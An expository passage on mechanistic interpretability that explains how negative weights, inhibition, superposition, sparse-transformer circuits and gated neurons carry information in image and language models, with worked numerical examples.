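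*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examines one of these units, number 379 in mixed3b, by recording its pre-activation on images from ImageNet. The mean was about −200, and the unit fired in only 11% of cases. Strong positive values came from curves in the preferred orientation, and weak positive ones from curves that were too flat or slightly rotated. Values near zero came mostly from straight lines and images without arcs. The most negative values came from curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation. The pre-activation distinguishes an opposing curve from no curve, but the ReLU removes this distinction before the next layer.

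Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and opposing curves. The groups separated cleanly by activation. But most of the images that made the unit fire did so weakly, and many of those had no obvious curve. When the researchers weighted each activation by how often it occurred, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's average output. They attribute much of the rest to subtle curves that the labelling missed.

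Inhibition from opposing curves may also remove what *Curve Detectors* calls echoes, which are weak responses to a curve turned by 180 degrees. Curve detectors in the two layers before mixed3b have echoes, but those in mixed3b don't. Suppose an early detector gives 1 for its preferred curve and 0.2 for the opposite one, and a second detector does the reverse. A later unit that only added up detectors of the first kind would keep the echo of 0.2. If it also subtracts the second detector's activation, it receives 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for the preferred curve and 0.2 − 1 = −0.8 for the opposite one, which the ReLU turns into zero.

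In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested their account of the weights by using its main ideas to build an artificial network by hand. The artificial curve neurons approximated the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations. This is strong evidence that the researchers understood how the original network detects drawn curves, but weaker evidence about photographs, where many smaller, unexplained weights may also matter.

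### Why a network needs negative weights

Wang, Powell and colleagues (2022), in *Why do networks have inhibitory/negative connections?*, proved that even a very large network cannot manage without negative weights, although a bias can keep a unit off until it receives enough excitation.

Suppose every weight in a network is zero or positive and the activation function, like ReLU, never falls as its input rises. The biases can have any value. Raising one input then never lowers any pre-activation or activation in the first layer, and the same holds for each later layer. Such a network is **monotone**, meaning that raising an input never lowers the output.

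Exclusive-or (XOR) is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. As the inputs go from (0, 0) to (1, 0) to (1, 1), the correct output goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0. A monotone network's output cannot fall on the last step, however many neurons or layers the network has. If it outputs 1 at (1, 0), it must output at least 1 at (1, 1), where the correct output is 0. Whatever it outputs at (1, 0), its errors at these two points add up to at least 1, so one of them is at least ½.

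One negative weight is enough to solve the problem. Suppose the network has two hidden units, h₁ = ReLU(*a* + *b*) and h₂ = ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1), and its output is h₁ − 2h₂. When one input is 1, h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0, so the output is 1. When both are 1, h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 1, so the output is 2 − 2 = 0.

The proof also rules out tasks that are more ordinary for an image classifier than XOR. A monotone network cannot test whether *a* is greater than *b*, because raising *b* would have to turn the output off. The car detector makes a similar comparison between windows above and windows below. A monotone network also cannot pick out a closed region of its input space, such as medium values of two quantities, or a class made up of several separate regions.

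The proof does not cover GELU and SiLU, which fall slightly before they rise. It also applies to networks as a whole and does not explain what any particular negative weight is for. A network needs only one negative weight to compute XOR, but about half the weights in a typical trained network are negative, according to *Diverse visual feature selectivity is enabled through inhibitory feature surrounds* (Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez, 2024).

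### What the most inhibiting images leave out

Interpretability researchers commonly explain a feature by the parts it combines, such as legs, ears and eyes for a rabbit detector, or curves for an eye detector. Hamblin and colleagues argue that this account is "fundamentally incomplete" because it leaves out inhibition. They propose that a feature has an inhibitory surround, a term from vision science. A cell in the retina may respond to light at one spot and be less active when light falls around that spot. In their theory, inhibition lets a network build many different features that each respond selectively. They tested this by "virtual lesioning", or removing inhibitory connections from a network, and developed a way to visualise a feature's surround.

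Researchers often describe a unit by the images that excite it most. An obvious way to study its inhibition is to look at the images that drive its pre-activation lowest. In some experiments, people see both sets of images and then decide which set new images belong to. If they succeed, the researchers count the unit as interpretable.

But a ReLU unit passes on the size of a positive pre-activation and outputs zero for any negative one. Training adjusts the network only through its output, so it does not directly push the pre-activation lower for some of the images with zero output than for others. The most inhibiting images may still form a recognisable group, as the opposing curves of unit 379 do. Yet most of them contain little that would have activated the unit even without the inhibition, so the inhibition did not change its output.

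The informative images are those where inhibition overrules strong excitation. To find them, start from the **attribution vector**, which lists each input's weight times its activation. Add up its positive entries to get E+ and its negative entries to get E−. The pre-activation is then

z = E+ + E− + bias

A **maximally tense image** is one for which E+ and E− are both large in magnitude, so the unit receives strong excitation and strong inhibition at once.

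An imaginary banana detector shows why these images are useful. It has weights of 3 on yellow, 3 on crescent shapes and −5 on night sky, and a bias of −4. Each input is 0 or 1.

| Image | E+ | E− | Pre-activation | Activation | Activation without inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana on a plate | 6 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Blank wall | 0 | 0 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| Starry sky | 0 | −5 | −9 | 0 | 0 |
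| Yellow crescent moon at night | 6 | −5 | −3 | 0 | 2 |

The starry sky has the lowest pre-activation, but it would not activate the unit even without the inhibition. Removing the inhibition changes only the moon's activation, so the negative weight's role is to keep the unit from activating for a crescent moon as if it were a banana. Ranking images by pre-activation would not single out the moon, because its −3 is higher than the blank wall's −4. Ranking them by the smaller of E+ and the size of E− would put the moon first.

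*Curve Detectors* contains part of what such an analysis needs for unit 379. The researchers computed the unit's attribution vector and used the absolute values of its entries to generate images, so that features that inhibited the unit would appear as well as those that excited it. The images reveal subtle curves that a person would miss, but they do not show which curves excited the unit and which inhibited it. Separating the entries by sign before generating the images would show this.

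One of their experiments in effect used a tense stimulus. They rotated angles made of two straight lines, and the unit responded when either line followed the tangent of its preferred curve. The response was weaker on one side of the resulting plot because the other line faced outwards instead of inwards and inhibited the unit. An S-shaped line would probably be another tense stimulus, since it puts a matching curve close to an opposing one.

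The curve detectors' connections pass through an intermediate step with fewer channels and its own ReLU. For their diagrams, Olah and colleagues multiplied the weights of the two steps together, which ignores that ReLU. Values of E+ and E− calculated from the combined weights are approximate, because the ReLU may have clipped some excitation and inhibition.

### Superposition and interference

In the moon example, the excitation was real evidence for a banana. In a trained network, the excitation that an inhibitory weight counteracts may instead be a by-product of how the network stores its features.

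InceptionV1 has a car detector in layer mixed4c but no equally pure one in the next layer. There, it spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect other things, particularly dogs. This is a case of superposition, which Olah and colleagues suggest saves neurons. Later layers can usually distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together. A neuron further on in the network responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things like this are called **polysemantic**.

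When features share neurons, one feature can have an unwanted effect on the detection of another, called **interference**. For example, if a later unit detects cars using neurons that also respond to dogs, a picture of a dog will excite it.

Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied how networks compute with shared neurons. They trained small networks to output the absolute value of every input. Each input was usually zero and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1. The absolute value is easy to build from two ReLU units:

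|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

One unit fires when x is positive and the other when x is negative, and both add to the output. A network with three inputs and six hidden neurons learned this solution almost exactly, using two neurons for each input.

The researchers then trained networks with 100 inputs and only 40 hidden neurons. Giving each input its own pair of neurons would have required 200. When each input was nonzero at least 30% of the time, every neuron was still used for a single input. At 10%, a few neurons were used for more than one, and at 0.1%, all of them were used for many. Sharing neurons works better when inputs are rare because two inputs are seldom active at once. The network then only has to keep interference out of outputs that should be zero, so the interference does less damage.

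In one trained network, Elhage and colleagues traced how inhibition made sharing possible. A shared neuron received two inputs with unequal weights, and its output weights were unequal the other way round. With their illustrative weights, the neuron is

h = ReLU(2x₁ − ½x₂)

and it adds ½h to the output for |x₁| and 2h to the output for |x₂|. Its job is to handle positive x₁ and negative x₂, leaving the opposite signs to other neurons.

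1. If x₂ = −1 and x₁ = 0, then h = ½. The second output receives 1, which is correct, and the first receives only ¼ by mistake.
2. If x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, then h = 2. The first output receives 1, which is correct, but the second receives 4 when it should be 0.
3. Another neuron now inhibits the second output whenever x₁ is positive. Suppose it contributes −5. The total is 4 − 5 = −1, and the output's ReLU turns that into the correct answer, 0.
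4. If x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, then h = 2.5. The second output receives 5 − 5 = 0, although the correct answer is 1. The inhibition has removed a real signal along with the interference.

The last error remains because it is rare. If each input is nonzero 1% of the time, independently of the other, both are nonzero only once in 10,000 cases. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) caution that this observation establishes the mechanism only in the toy network the researchers inspected.

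### Rejecting a lookalike or cancelling interference

When x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the second output has E+ = 4 and E− = −5, so it is as tense as the banana detector is on an image of the moon. But |x₂| does not depend on x₁, so the task does not require x₁ to inhibit this output. The network needs this inhibition only because it uses the same neuron for both inputs.

The XOR network produces similar numbers at (1, 1), where its output has E+ = 2 and E− = −2, but there the inhibition is needed to compute XOR. We therefore cannot use E+ and E− to distinguish this **functional inhibition** from inhibition that cancels interference.

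In a toy network, a researcher can distinguish functional inhibition from inhibition that cancels interference by changing the number of hidden units. Computing six absolute values takes 12 hidden units if each input has its own pair, and no unit then has to inhibit an output. With 10, 8 or 6 hidden units, there are too few for each input to have its own pair, and inhibition may develop to control the interference. An XOR output, by contrast, needs a negative weight somewhere in the network however many units are available. Inhibition that disappears in the wider network was therefore cancelling interference, while any that remains may be functional.

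This test requires knowing exactly what the network should compute and how many neurons it would need to avoid sharing them, and nobody can specify either for InceptionV1. If a picture of a dog both excites and inhibits a car detector, a researcher could conclude that the network has learned to reject dogs that look like cars. Alternatively, the dog may have excited the detector only because the car feature is stored in dog detectors, and the inhibition cancels that excitation. One negative weight could serve both purposes, since a dog filling the view is evidence against a car.

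Elhage and colleagues report that the share of polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1 grows in later layers. They suggest that this is because high-level features, such as floppy ears, are rarer than the edges that early layers detect. Interference may therefore explain more of the inhibition late in the network than of the inhibition between curve detectors. The opposing curves also form a regular pattern that rotates with the preferred orientation, which would be a strange coincidence if the weights only cancelled interference between unrelated features. Neither argument is enough to determine the purpose of a particular weight.

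### Attempts to separate the two since 2025

Recent work has made progress mostly in small networks whose task the researchers chose. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) reads the computation from the signs of the weights in networks trained on logical formulas. Hidden neurons with a negative output weight are "negative witnesses", which give evidence that a formula is false. In one example, a false formula still sent some positive signal to the output, and a neuron that fired for that combination of inputs cancelled the signal. The network also tended to give two inputs from the same clause opposite weights into such a neuron, which keeps it quiet when the clause is true. Because the formula is known, a reader can check whether each negative witness responds to a false case.

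Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, chose a task with no functional inhibition between inputs. Their network had 50 hidden neurons and had to output ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs, each active 2% of the time. According to Shi and colleagues, each input in the trained solution used 5 to 7 neurons, and 10 to 12 inputs shared each neuron. When the researchers moved one input's activation pattern to the neurons of another, the strongest output moved with it in every pair they tested.

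This network also reduced interference by shrinking its outputs. An active output rose by only about 0.81 for each unit of input, when it should have risen by 1. This made the active output slightly too low but reduced interference in the many inactive ones. So an attribution score from such a network may understate an input's effect because the network shrinks all its outputs, even where no particular input inhibits the output.

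The amount of interference to control depends on how researchers train the network. With the usual squared error, the same network handled half of the inputs well and dropped the rest. It shared neurons across all the inputs when the researchers raised errors to the fourth power, which penalises large errors more heavily. An earlier experiment also seemed to show sharing under squared error, but according to Shi and colleagues, its advantage disappeared when later researchers removed a term that mixed the inputs into one another's targets.

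Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, measured how hidden units in full-sized image classifiers affect the output, instead of what activates them. They used ResNet-50, a later and deeper convolutional network, and all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. For each image, they applied integrated gradients to the score of the network's top category and separately summed each channel's positive and negative contributions. A channel is a set of units that share the same weights at different positions in the image.

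Hidden activations were all zero or positive, but many contributions were negative, so a highly active unit could be lowering the chosen category's score. In early layers, channels that strongly raised the score at some positions also tended to strongly lower it at others. This correlation weakened steadily with depth. Melander and colleagues suggest that early channels carry edges and textures shared by neighbouring parts of an image, and that the opposing contributions remove this overlap, as cells in the retina do.

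The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder to find groups of channels that contribute together. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reconstruct its input from an internal code, and a sparse one uses only a few elements of the code at a time. Removing 2% of channels, chosen from the two groups most closely related to the "black widow" category, greatly reduced accuracy on that category and left others largely unaffected. Groups found from contributions were better targets for removal than groups found from activations.

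This only partly closes the gap. It leaves out units that are active but have no effect on the answer. However, a unit that cancels interference lowers the output, so it would get a negative score like any other inhibitory unit. The groups also come only from positive contributions, and Melander and colleagues leave the negative ones to future work.

A complete list of a network's features would help more, because researchers could then check whether the excitation in a tense image came from a feature that was really present. Sparse autoencoders are the main tool for making such lists, and researchers have used them on InceptionV1's early layers to connect some puzzling neurons to clear features. But the lists also introduce false vetoes. Training pushes an autoencoder to use few features at once, so a specific feature can activate in place of a general one. Shi and colleagues describe a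 case in the language model Gemma-2-2B where a feature for words beginning with S did not activate on "short", because a separate feature for that word already carried the information. Someone looking for inhibition might conclude that "short" had vetoed the general feature, although the autoencoder had caused the missing activation. The weights between listed features can also contain interference, which *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes as a central obstacle to explaining a model beyond single examples.

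## A sparse transformer that closes quotes and brackets: sign as type, magnitude as count

Weights that only carry interference are less of a problem in a network with few weights. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models in which most weights are exactly zero. Each neuron has only a few connections, so a person can trace them by hand. Two of the circuits they traced, one for closing quotation marks and one for closing brackets, are small enough to explain almost completely. In both, some units carry information that would be lost if we recorded only whether they were on or off.

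The models are transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Each token has a list of numbers called the residual stream, and each position in the list is a channel. Layers read from these channels and add their results back to them. MLP layers consist of ordinary neurons and process one token at a time. Attention heads move information between tokens. A head computes a query for the current token and a key for each token so far, and multiplies the query by each key. It converts the products into weights that sum to 1 and uses them to average a third set of numbers, the values.

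### Training and pruning

The models resemble GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, and were trained on Python code. After each training step, Gao and colleagues kept only the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with a dense network, in which nearly all weights are nonzero, and gradually reduced the number of weights they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remains. At many points in the network, they also kept only the quarter of activations with the largest absolute values, so strongly negative activations remain along with strongly positive ones.

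They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, and looked for the smallest circuit that could do each one. A node in these circuits is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. An optimisation procedure switches nodes on or off to keep both the task error and the number of active nodes low. Switching a node off freezes it at its average activation over the training data. The target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct answer.

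The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from a dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing only a circuit's nodes severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

### Closing a quotation mark

A Python string that opens with a double quote must close with one, and the same goes for single quotes. In the test examples, the string opens with `("` or `('`, each of which is a single token, and the model has to choose between `")` and `')`. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

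1. One residual channel encodes the double quote and another the single quote, according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025).
2. Two neurons in the first MLP layer combine these signals and write to two more channels. Channel 985 is positive for both kinds of quote. Channel 460 is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
3. At the end of the string, an attention head in layer 10 uses channel 985 for its keys. Its query is a positive constant, so most of its attention goes to the opening quote.
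4. The head takes its values from channel 460, and so copies the kind of quote to the final token. The model then predicts the matching closing quote.

Gao and colleagues describe 985 and 460 as neurons in their text, but their diagram shows them as residual channels. The difference matters because the models' GELU neurons cannot have strongly negative activations. A residual channel can have a strongly negative value because a neuron can write to it through a negative weight.

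In a simplified version, let *d* be 1 at an opening double quote, *s* be 1 at an opening single quote, and both be 0 elsewhere. The detector is then *d* + *s* and the type classifier is *d* − *s*. Suppose the query times the key is 5 at the quote and 0 at 20 other tokens. The quote receives e⁵/(e⁵ + 20), or about 0.88, of the attention, so the head outputs +0.88 for a double quote and −0.88 for a single one. Without the detector, the head would attend equally to all 21 tokens and its output would shrink to about ±0.05. The head would still find the quote without the classifier, but its output would not depend on the quote's type.

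To check that the query is constant, the researchers fixed it at one value for all the training data. This raised the loss less than a fifth as much as setting it to zero did. On ordinary code, channel 83, which receives the head's output, was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere, though the researchers chose it as an unusually clean example. The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of the circuit have 41 edges in total, and this task uses 9 of them.

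### Counting open brackets

In the bracket task, the model must close a flat list with one square bracket and the last row of a nested list with two. The second is a single token in its vocabulary. The circuit works as follows:

1. The token for an open bracket writes to three residual channels.
2. An attention head in layer 2 adds these channels into one value, which acts as a detector of open brackets. The head's query is nearly zero, so it gives every token the same weight and outputs the average of the detector over the context. It writes this average to channel 1249, which stands for nesting depth.
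3. A head in layer 4 uses the depth as its query. This head has a strong attention sink, a learned constant that competes with the tokens for attention but contributes no value. Only a large enough depth overcomes the sink.
4. When it does, the head writes a positive value to channel 1079, and the model predicts two closing brackets.

The average depends on the context's length as well as the number of brackets. Suppose the detector is 1 at each open bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the share of attention that is not on the sink is 1/(1 + e^(7.5 − 100 × average)). With these made-up numbers, the threshold is an average of 0.075.

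| Context | Open brackets | Tokens | Average | Attention that escapes the sink | Closing brackets predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.08 | One (correct) |
| Short nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.92 | Two (correct) |
| Long nested list | 2 | 50 | 0.04 | 0.03 | One (wrong) |
| Short flat list after a comment containing an open bracket | 2 | 25 | 0.08 | 0.62 | Two (wrong) |

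Both nested lists contain two open brackets, but the extra tokens in the longer one lower its average below that of the short flat list.

Gao and colleagues predicted both errors from the circuit and then produced them in the model. A code comment that ended in an open bracket made the model close a flat list with two brackets. To test dilution, they ran the whole, unpruned model on nested lists of up to about 70 elements. On long lists the model failed to predict the double bracket, and the failure followed the falling activation of channel 1249. These successful predictions are better evidence for the circuit than a low loss on the original task, because nobody had selected the circuit to reproduce these errors.

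A later version of the paper adds that dilution also causes errors in dense models of similar ability. This may mean that they also average over the context, although a different mechanism could produce the same errors.

The bracket circuit is less complete than the quote circuit. The simplified version has 7 nodes and 4 edges but leaves out 11 attention channels in layer 3 and 48 neurons in layer 7. Layer 3 appears to amplify the depth signal from layer 2. When the researchers replaced its contribution to channel 1249 with a linear function of layer 2's, the loss on ordinary code rose by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 when they set the contribution to zero. They therefore removed layer 3 from the circuit and scaled up layer 2's output by hand. They warn that this kind of rescaling can hide superposition if used freely.

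### What "on" and "off" leave out

Describing channel 460 by the inputs that turn it on doesn't show whether a quote is single or double. If "on" means any nonzero value, the channel looks like a second detector for quotes of either kind. If "on" means a positive value, a single quote looks the same as no quote. Someone who read only the texts with the highest activations would see double quotes and not learn that the channel also identifies single ones.

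This channel can still work with two values if they are +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. The other tokens must then take one of these values too, but the head gives them little weight. In the simplified example, setting all 20 of them to +1 changes the output for a single quote from −0.88 to −0.88 + 0.12 = −0.76, which still gives the right answer.

Channel 1249 is harder to reduce to two values, because calling it "on inside a list" leaves out the nesting depth. A cut-off that separates flat from nested lists at 20 tokens would fail at 50. This problem would not show up in yes-or-no descriptions of the earlier units either, since the bracket detector is on at the same two tokens in a short nested list and a long one. Only channel 1079, after the threshold, fits a yes-or-no description well.

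To see how common such cases are, Gao and colleagues replaced every node in a circuit with a step function that had two adjustable output levels. Performance held up on many tasks, though the results were very noisy. Models with more total parameters or more nonzero weights tended to do better, but more nonzero weights also make circuits larger and so harder to describe.

Some nodes take more than two values but are still understandable. One node in the bracket task has three values, for positions outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list. Some attention keys grow steadily through the text, which gives recent tokens more weight. Gao and colleagues list such features as a limitation because a full explanation has to account for their magnitude as well as when they are active.

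*The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026) found a similar split in an ordinary dense model. The neurons' on/off states predicted the kind of processing a layer applied to a token about as accurately as their exact activations did (79.2% and 78.8%). But the exact activations predicted the size of the layer's output better, with an R² of 0.36 against 0.22.

Yes-or-no descriptions can also apply to single weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, had a language model write a short true-or-false test for when each weight matters. They then removed the weight everywhere except where the test was true, checked whether this preserved most of its effect on the loss, and ran the reverse check. By their strictest measure, 15% of the sampled nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model had a test that worked on new text, compared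 with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, a small dense model.

These tests revealed distinctions that a label for a whole neuron would hide. One neuron in OpenAI's model fires on numbers, but its nine input weights matter for different cases, such as one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. In another sparse model, some of a neuron's weights activated it on verbs of speech, and others suppressed it on verbs of thinking. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim note that their method finds when a weight matters, not what the weight computes. For example, a test that is true at every opening quote would correctly describe when a weight in the quote circuit matters, without showing whether that weight pushes towards a single or a double quote.

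### Circuits that pruning may invent

Pruning searches for any small set of nodes that gives the right answers, so it may find one that the full model does not use. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits. But pruning also found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time on a nonsense task, continuing with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A sensible task with the same names, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

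Pruning could even change what a unit's sign meant. One node was positive for male names in the original model, but in the pruned circuit it was negative for female names and no longer responded to male ones. A researcher who looked only at the pruned circuit would be wrong about both the node's sign and its meaning in the original model.

Drori also pruned for a task with two names, where the model must choose "him" or "her" to match the first name. All the examples used for pruning paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. Many pruned circuits did this and failed almost completely when both names had the same gender, while the full model still gave the correct pronoun a probability of 81%. One commenter suggested that such results occur because pruning a large network can remove important nodes whose effects happen to cancel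 in just the way the task needs.

When Drori removed nodes, he set them to zero instead of to their average, which made the circuits smaller and, he suspects, less faithful. He concludes that the pruning method is at fault and leaves open whether sparse training is worthwhile. The criticism also applies less to the quote and bracket circuits, because Gao and colleagues checked parts of them in the unpruned model. They acknowledge that their circuits fall short of a stricter test, causal scrubbing. In that test, swapping any two activations that researchers claim mean the same thing must not affect performance. The test is harder to pass when activations carry information in their magnitude.

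### Cost, size and dense models

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability, partly because graphics processors are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers and gain little from scattered zeros. At a fixed total size, making a model sparser shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions. Making the model larger improves this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey published a year later, reports the same limit.

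The researchers do not expect sparse training to produce a frontier model, so much of the value of their results depends on whether they also apply to dense models. In a preliminary test, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with linear maps called bridges to translate between their activations. They changed the quote-type channel in the sparse model from double to single and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model's probability of a single quote rose steeply. A similar edit on another task had a weaker effect.

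Researchers have since tried to make existing models sparse directly. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) cut the attention connections in models of up to 7 billion parameters to about 0.4% of the original number without increasing the loss. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026), Yan, Huang and colleagues approximated each dense weight matrix as the product of two sparse ones. They replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in the smallest GPT-2 and, after some further training, reached a loss of 3.44. A model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45 but needed about 140 times as much text. In a 27-billion-parameter model, they replaced only one matrix.

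Yan and colleagues choose the units of a circuit by their positive attribution to the correct answer, which favours excitation. A unit that suppresses the answer would rank low however much it matters. Leaving out such units can make a circuit look better than it is. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, note that a circuit can give the right answer a higher probability than the full model does if the omitted neurons mostly suppress it. Their own model is sparse in a different way, with only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer allowed to be active at once. It uses ReLU, so none of its neurons can represent two kinds of quote by opposite signs.

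It is also unclear how to decide whether a sparse and a dense model use the same circuit. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and sparse versions of one transformer on short logical proofs. The circuits shared many attention heads when a fixed rule broke ties between equally ranked heads, but far fewer when ties were broken at random. When they compared groups of connections instead of heads, the overlap was sometimes close to chance.

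## Language-model neurons whose negative activations carry meaning

The sparse transformer stored the type of a quotation mark in the sign of a residual channel, because its GELU neurons could not go far below zero. Many current language models, including the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, instead use neurons whose activations can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive.

### The gated neuron

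A gated neuron reads the residual stream twice, with two separate lists of weights called w_gate and w_in. It multiplies each list by the residual stream, entry by entry, and adds up the products. The two sums are the gate value and the linear input. The neuron then applies an activation function, usually SiLU, to the gate value and multiplies the result by the linear input:

h = SiLU(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

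Here x is the residual stream at one token, after a rescaling step. The activation h multiplies a third list of weights, w_out, and the neuron adds the result to the residual stream. Gemma models use GELU instead of SiLU, which makes little difference to what follows.

The table gives the activation for three gate values, each with a positive and a negative linear input.

| Gate value | After SiLU | Activation if the linear input is 2 | Activation if the linear input is −2 |
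|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (open) | 2.86 | 5.72 | −5.72 |
| −1 (weakly negative) | −0.27 | −0.54 | 0.54 |
| −6 (closed) | −0.01 | −0.03 | 0.03 |

A positive gate value preserves the sign of the linear input, a weakly negative one reverses it, and a strongly negative one brings the activation close to zero. The reversed activation is usually small because SiLU never falls below −0.28, but the linear input has no such limit, so the activation can still be large. For example, a gate value of −1 and a linear input of 20 give an activation of −5.4.

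If every weight in both w_in and w_out changes sign, the linear input and h change sign too, but the neuron's output, h × w_out, stays the same. Training doesn't favor either version, so whether a neuron responds to some concept with +5 or −5 depends on its random starting weights. The sign of an activation therefore has meaning only together with w_out. An activation of −5 makes the word "review" less likely if w_out points towards "review", and more likely if it points away.

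The gate has no such symmetry, since SiLU(3) is 2.86 and SiLU(−3) is −0.14. A negative gate value is therefore different from a negative activation, so experimental findings about one may not apply to the other.

Researchers often label a neuron by collecting the texts on which its activation is highest. These texts show a ReLU neuron at its strongest, but a gated neuron can also have large negative activations, so they show only its positive side, and the choice of that side is arbitrary.

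### Comparing what a neuron reads with what it writes

Neurons can be classified despite the arbitrary sign by using relations between their weights that the flip does not change. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of weights point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Flipping both w_in and w_out does not change the similarity between them, so its sign is meaningful. The flip reverses the sign of the similarity between w_gate and w_out, so the paper uses only the absolute value for that pair. A cut-off of 0.5 gives six classes. The last column shows each class's share of the 352,256 MLP neurons in OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

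| Class | w_in and w_out | w_gate and w_out | What the neuron does when its gate is open | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Similar | Aligned | Strengthens the direction it detects | 0.1% |
| Conditional enrichment | Similar | Unrelated | Strengthens a direction if a separate condition holds | 34.7% |
| Depletion | Opposite | Aligned | Weakens the direction it detects | 0.2% |
| Conditional depletion | Opposite | Unrelated | Weakens a direction if a separate condition holds | 3.5% |
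| Proportional change | Unrelated | Aligned | Adds or subtracts the gate's direction, depending on the linear input | 6.8% |
| Orthogonal output | Unrelated | Unrelated | Writes a direction it does not read | 54.6% |

Conditional enrichment neurons show why negative activations can't be treated as inactivity. Suppose the gate opens when the model is predicting a verb, and w_in and w_out both point towards "review". The activation is then positive if the residual stream already points towards "review" and negative if it points away, and in both cases the neuron pushes the residual stream further the same way.

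Gerstner and Schütze measured twelve models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. In all of them, the typical similarity between w_in and w_out was positive in the early-middle layers and negative in the last ones. In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons wrote to a direction they also read, rising to half in layers 7 to 11, and more than 80% of these did conditional enrichment. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the earlier neurons add related concepts, such as Dublin after Ireland, and the later ones remove information that the next token does not need. They based this interpretation on the weights and had not yet tested it by removing neurons.

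The pattern may not extend to models without gates. Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, trained models with ordinary GELU neurons and compared each neuron's output weights with the direction it responded to, averaged over real inputs. In their 405-million-parameter model, the output weights of 83% of neurons pointed against that direction, up from half before training, so most neurons reduce the signal that made them fire.

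### Two neurons that push towards a word with negative activations

For six OLMo-7B neurons, one per class, Gerstner and Schütze also looked at the texts in a 20-million-token sample that produced the strongest positive and negative activations. They chose neurons in the last layers with a clear effect on a few output words, so these six are easier to interpret than most.

One such neuron affects the word "when". Its w_out points away from "when", so a negative activation makes the word more likely. The gate opens when the residual stream does not yet point towards "when", and the linear input is negative when time-related words are likely. Both conditions held in a text that broke off after "puts you on multiple webpages at", where the activation reached −6.14. The largest positive activation was 2.67, in a context where the neuron made "when" less likely. Someone who looked only at the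 highest activations would conclude that the neuron suppresses "when" and would miss its stronger effect, which is to make the word more likely.

Another neuron, in the last layer, affects "again". Its w_gate and w_out both point away from "again" and its w_in points roughly towards it. Gerstner and Schütze found activations of three kinds:

| State of the residual stream | Gate value | Linear input | Activation | Effect on "again" |
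|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence both for and against "again" | Positive | Positive | Positive | Less likely |
| Points away from "again" | Positive | Negative | Negative | More likely |
| Points weakly towards "again" | Weakly negative | Positive | Negative | More likely |

The positive activations often came just before words such as "meanwhile" or "instead", where the neuron may keep the model from predicting the similar word "again". The strongest negative activations came in texts with no apparent connection to "again". Gerstner and Schütze suspect that the residual stream may point away from "again" in these texts only because of interference, in which unrelated concepts overlap with that direction, and that the neuron corrects for it.

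Weaker negative activations appeared where "again" was a plausible next word, such as after "once". In these cases the neuron reinforces a prediction already weakly present in the residual stream, even though its weights place it in the depletion class. This is possible only because the gate uses SiLU, which is slightly negative for inputs below zero. With ReLU, the activation would be zero.

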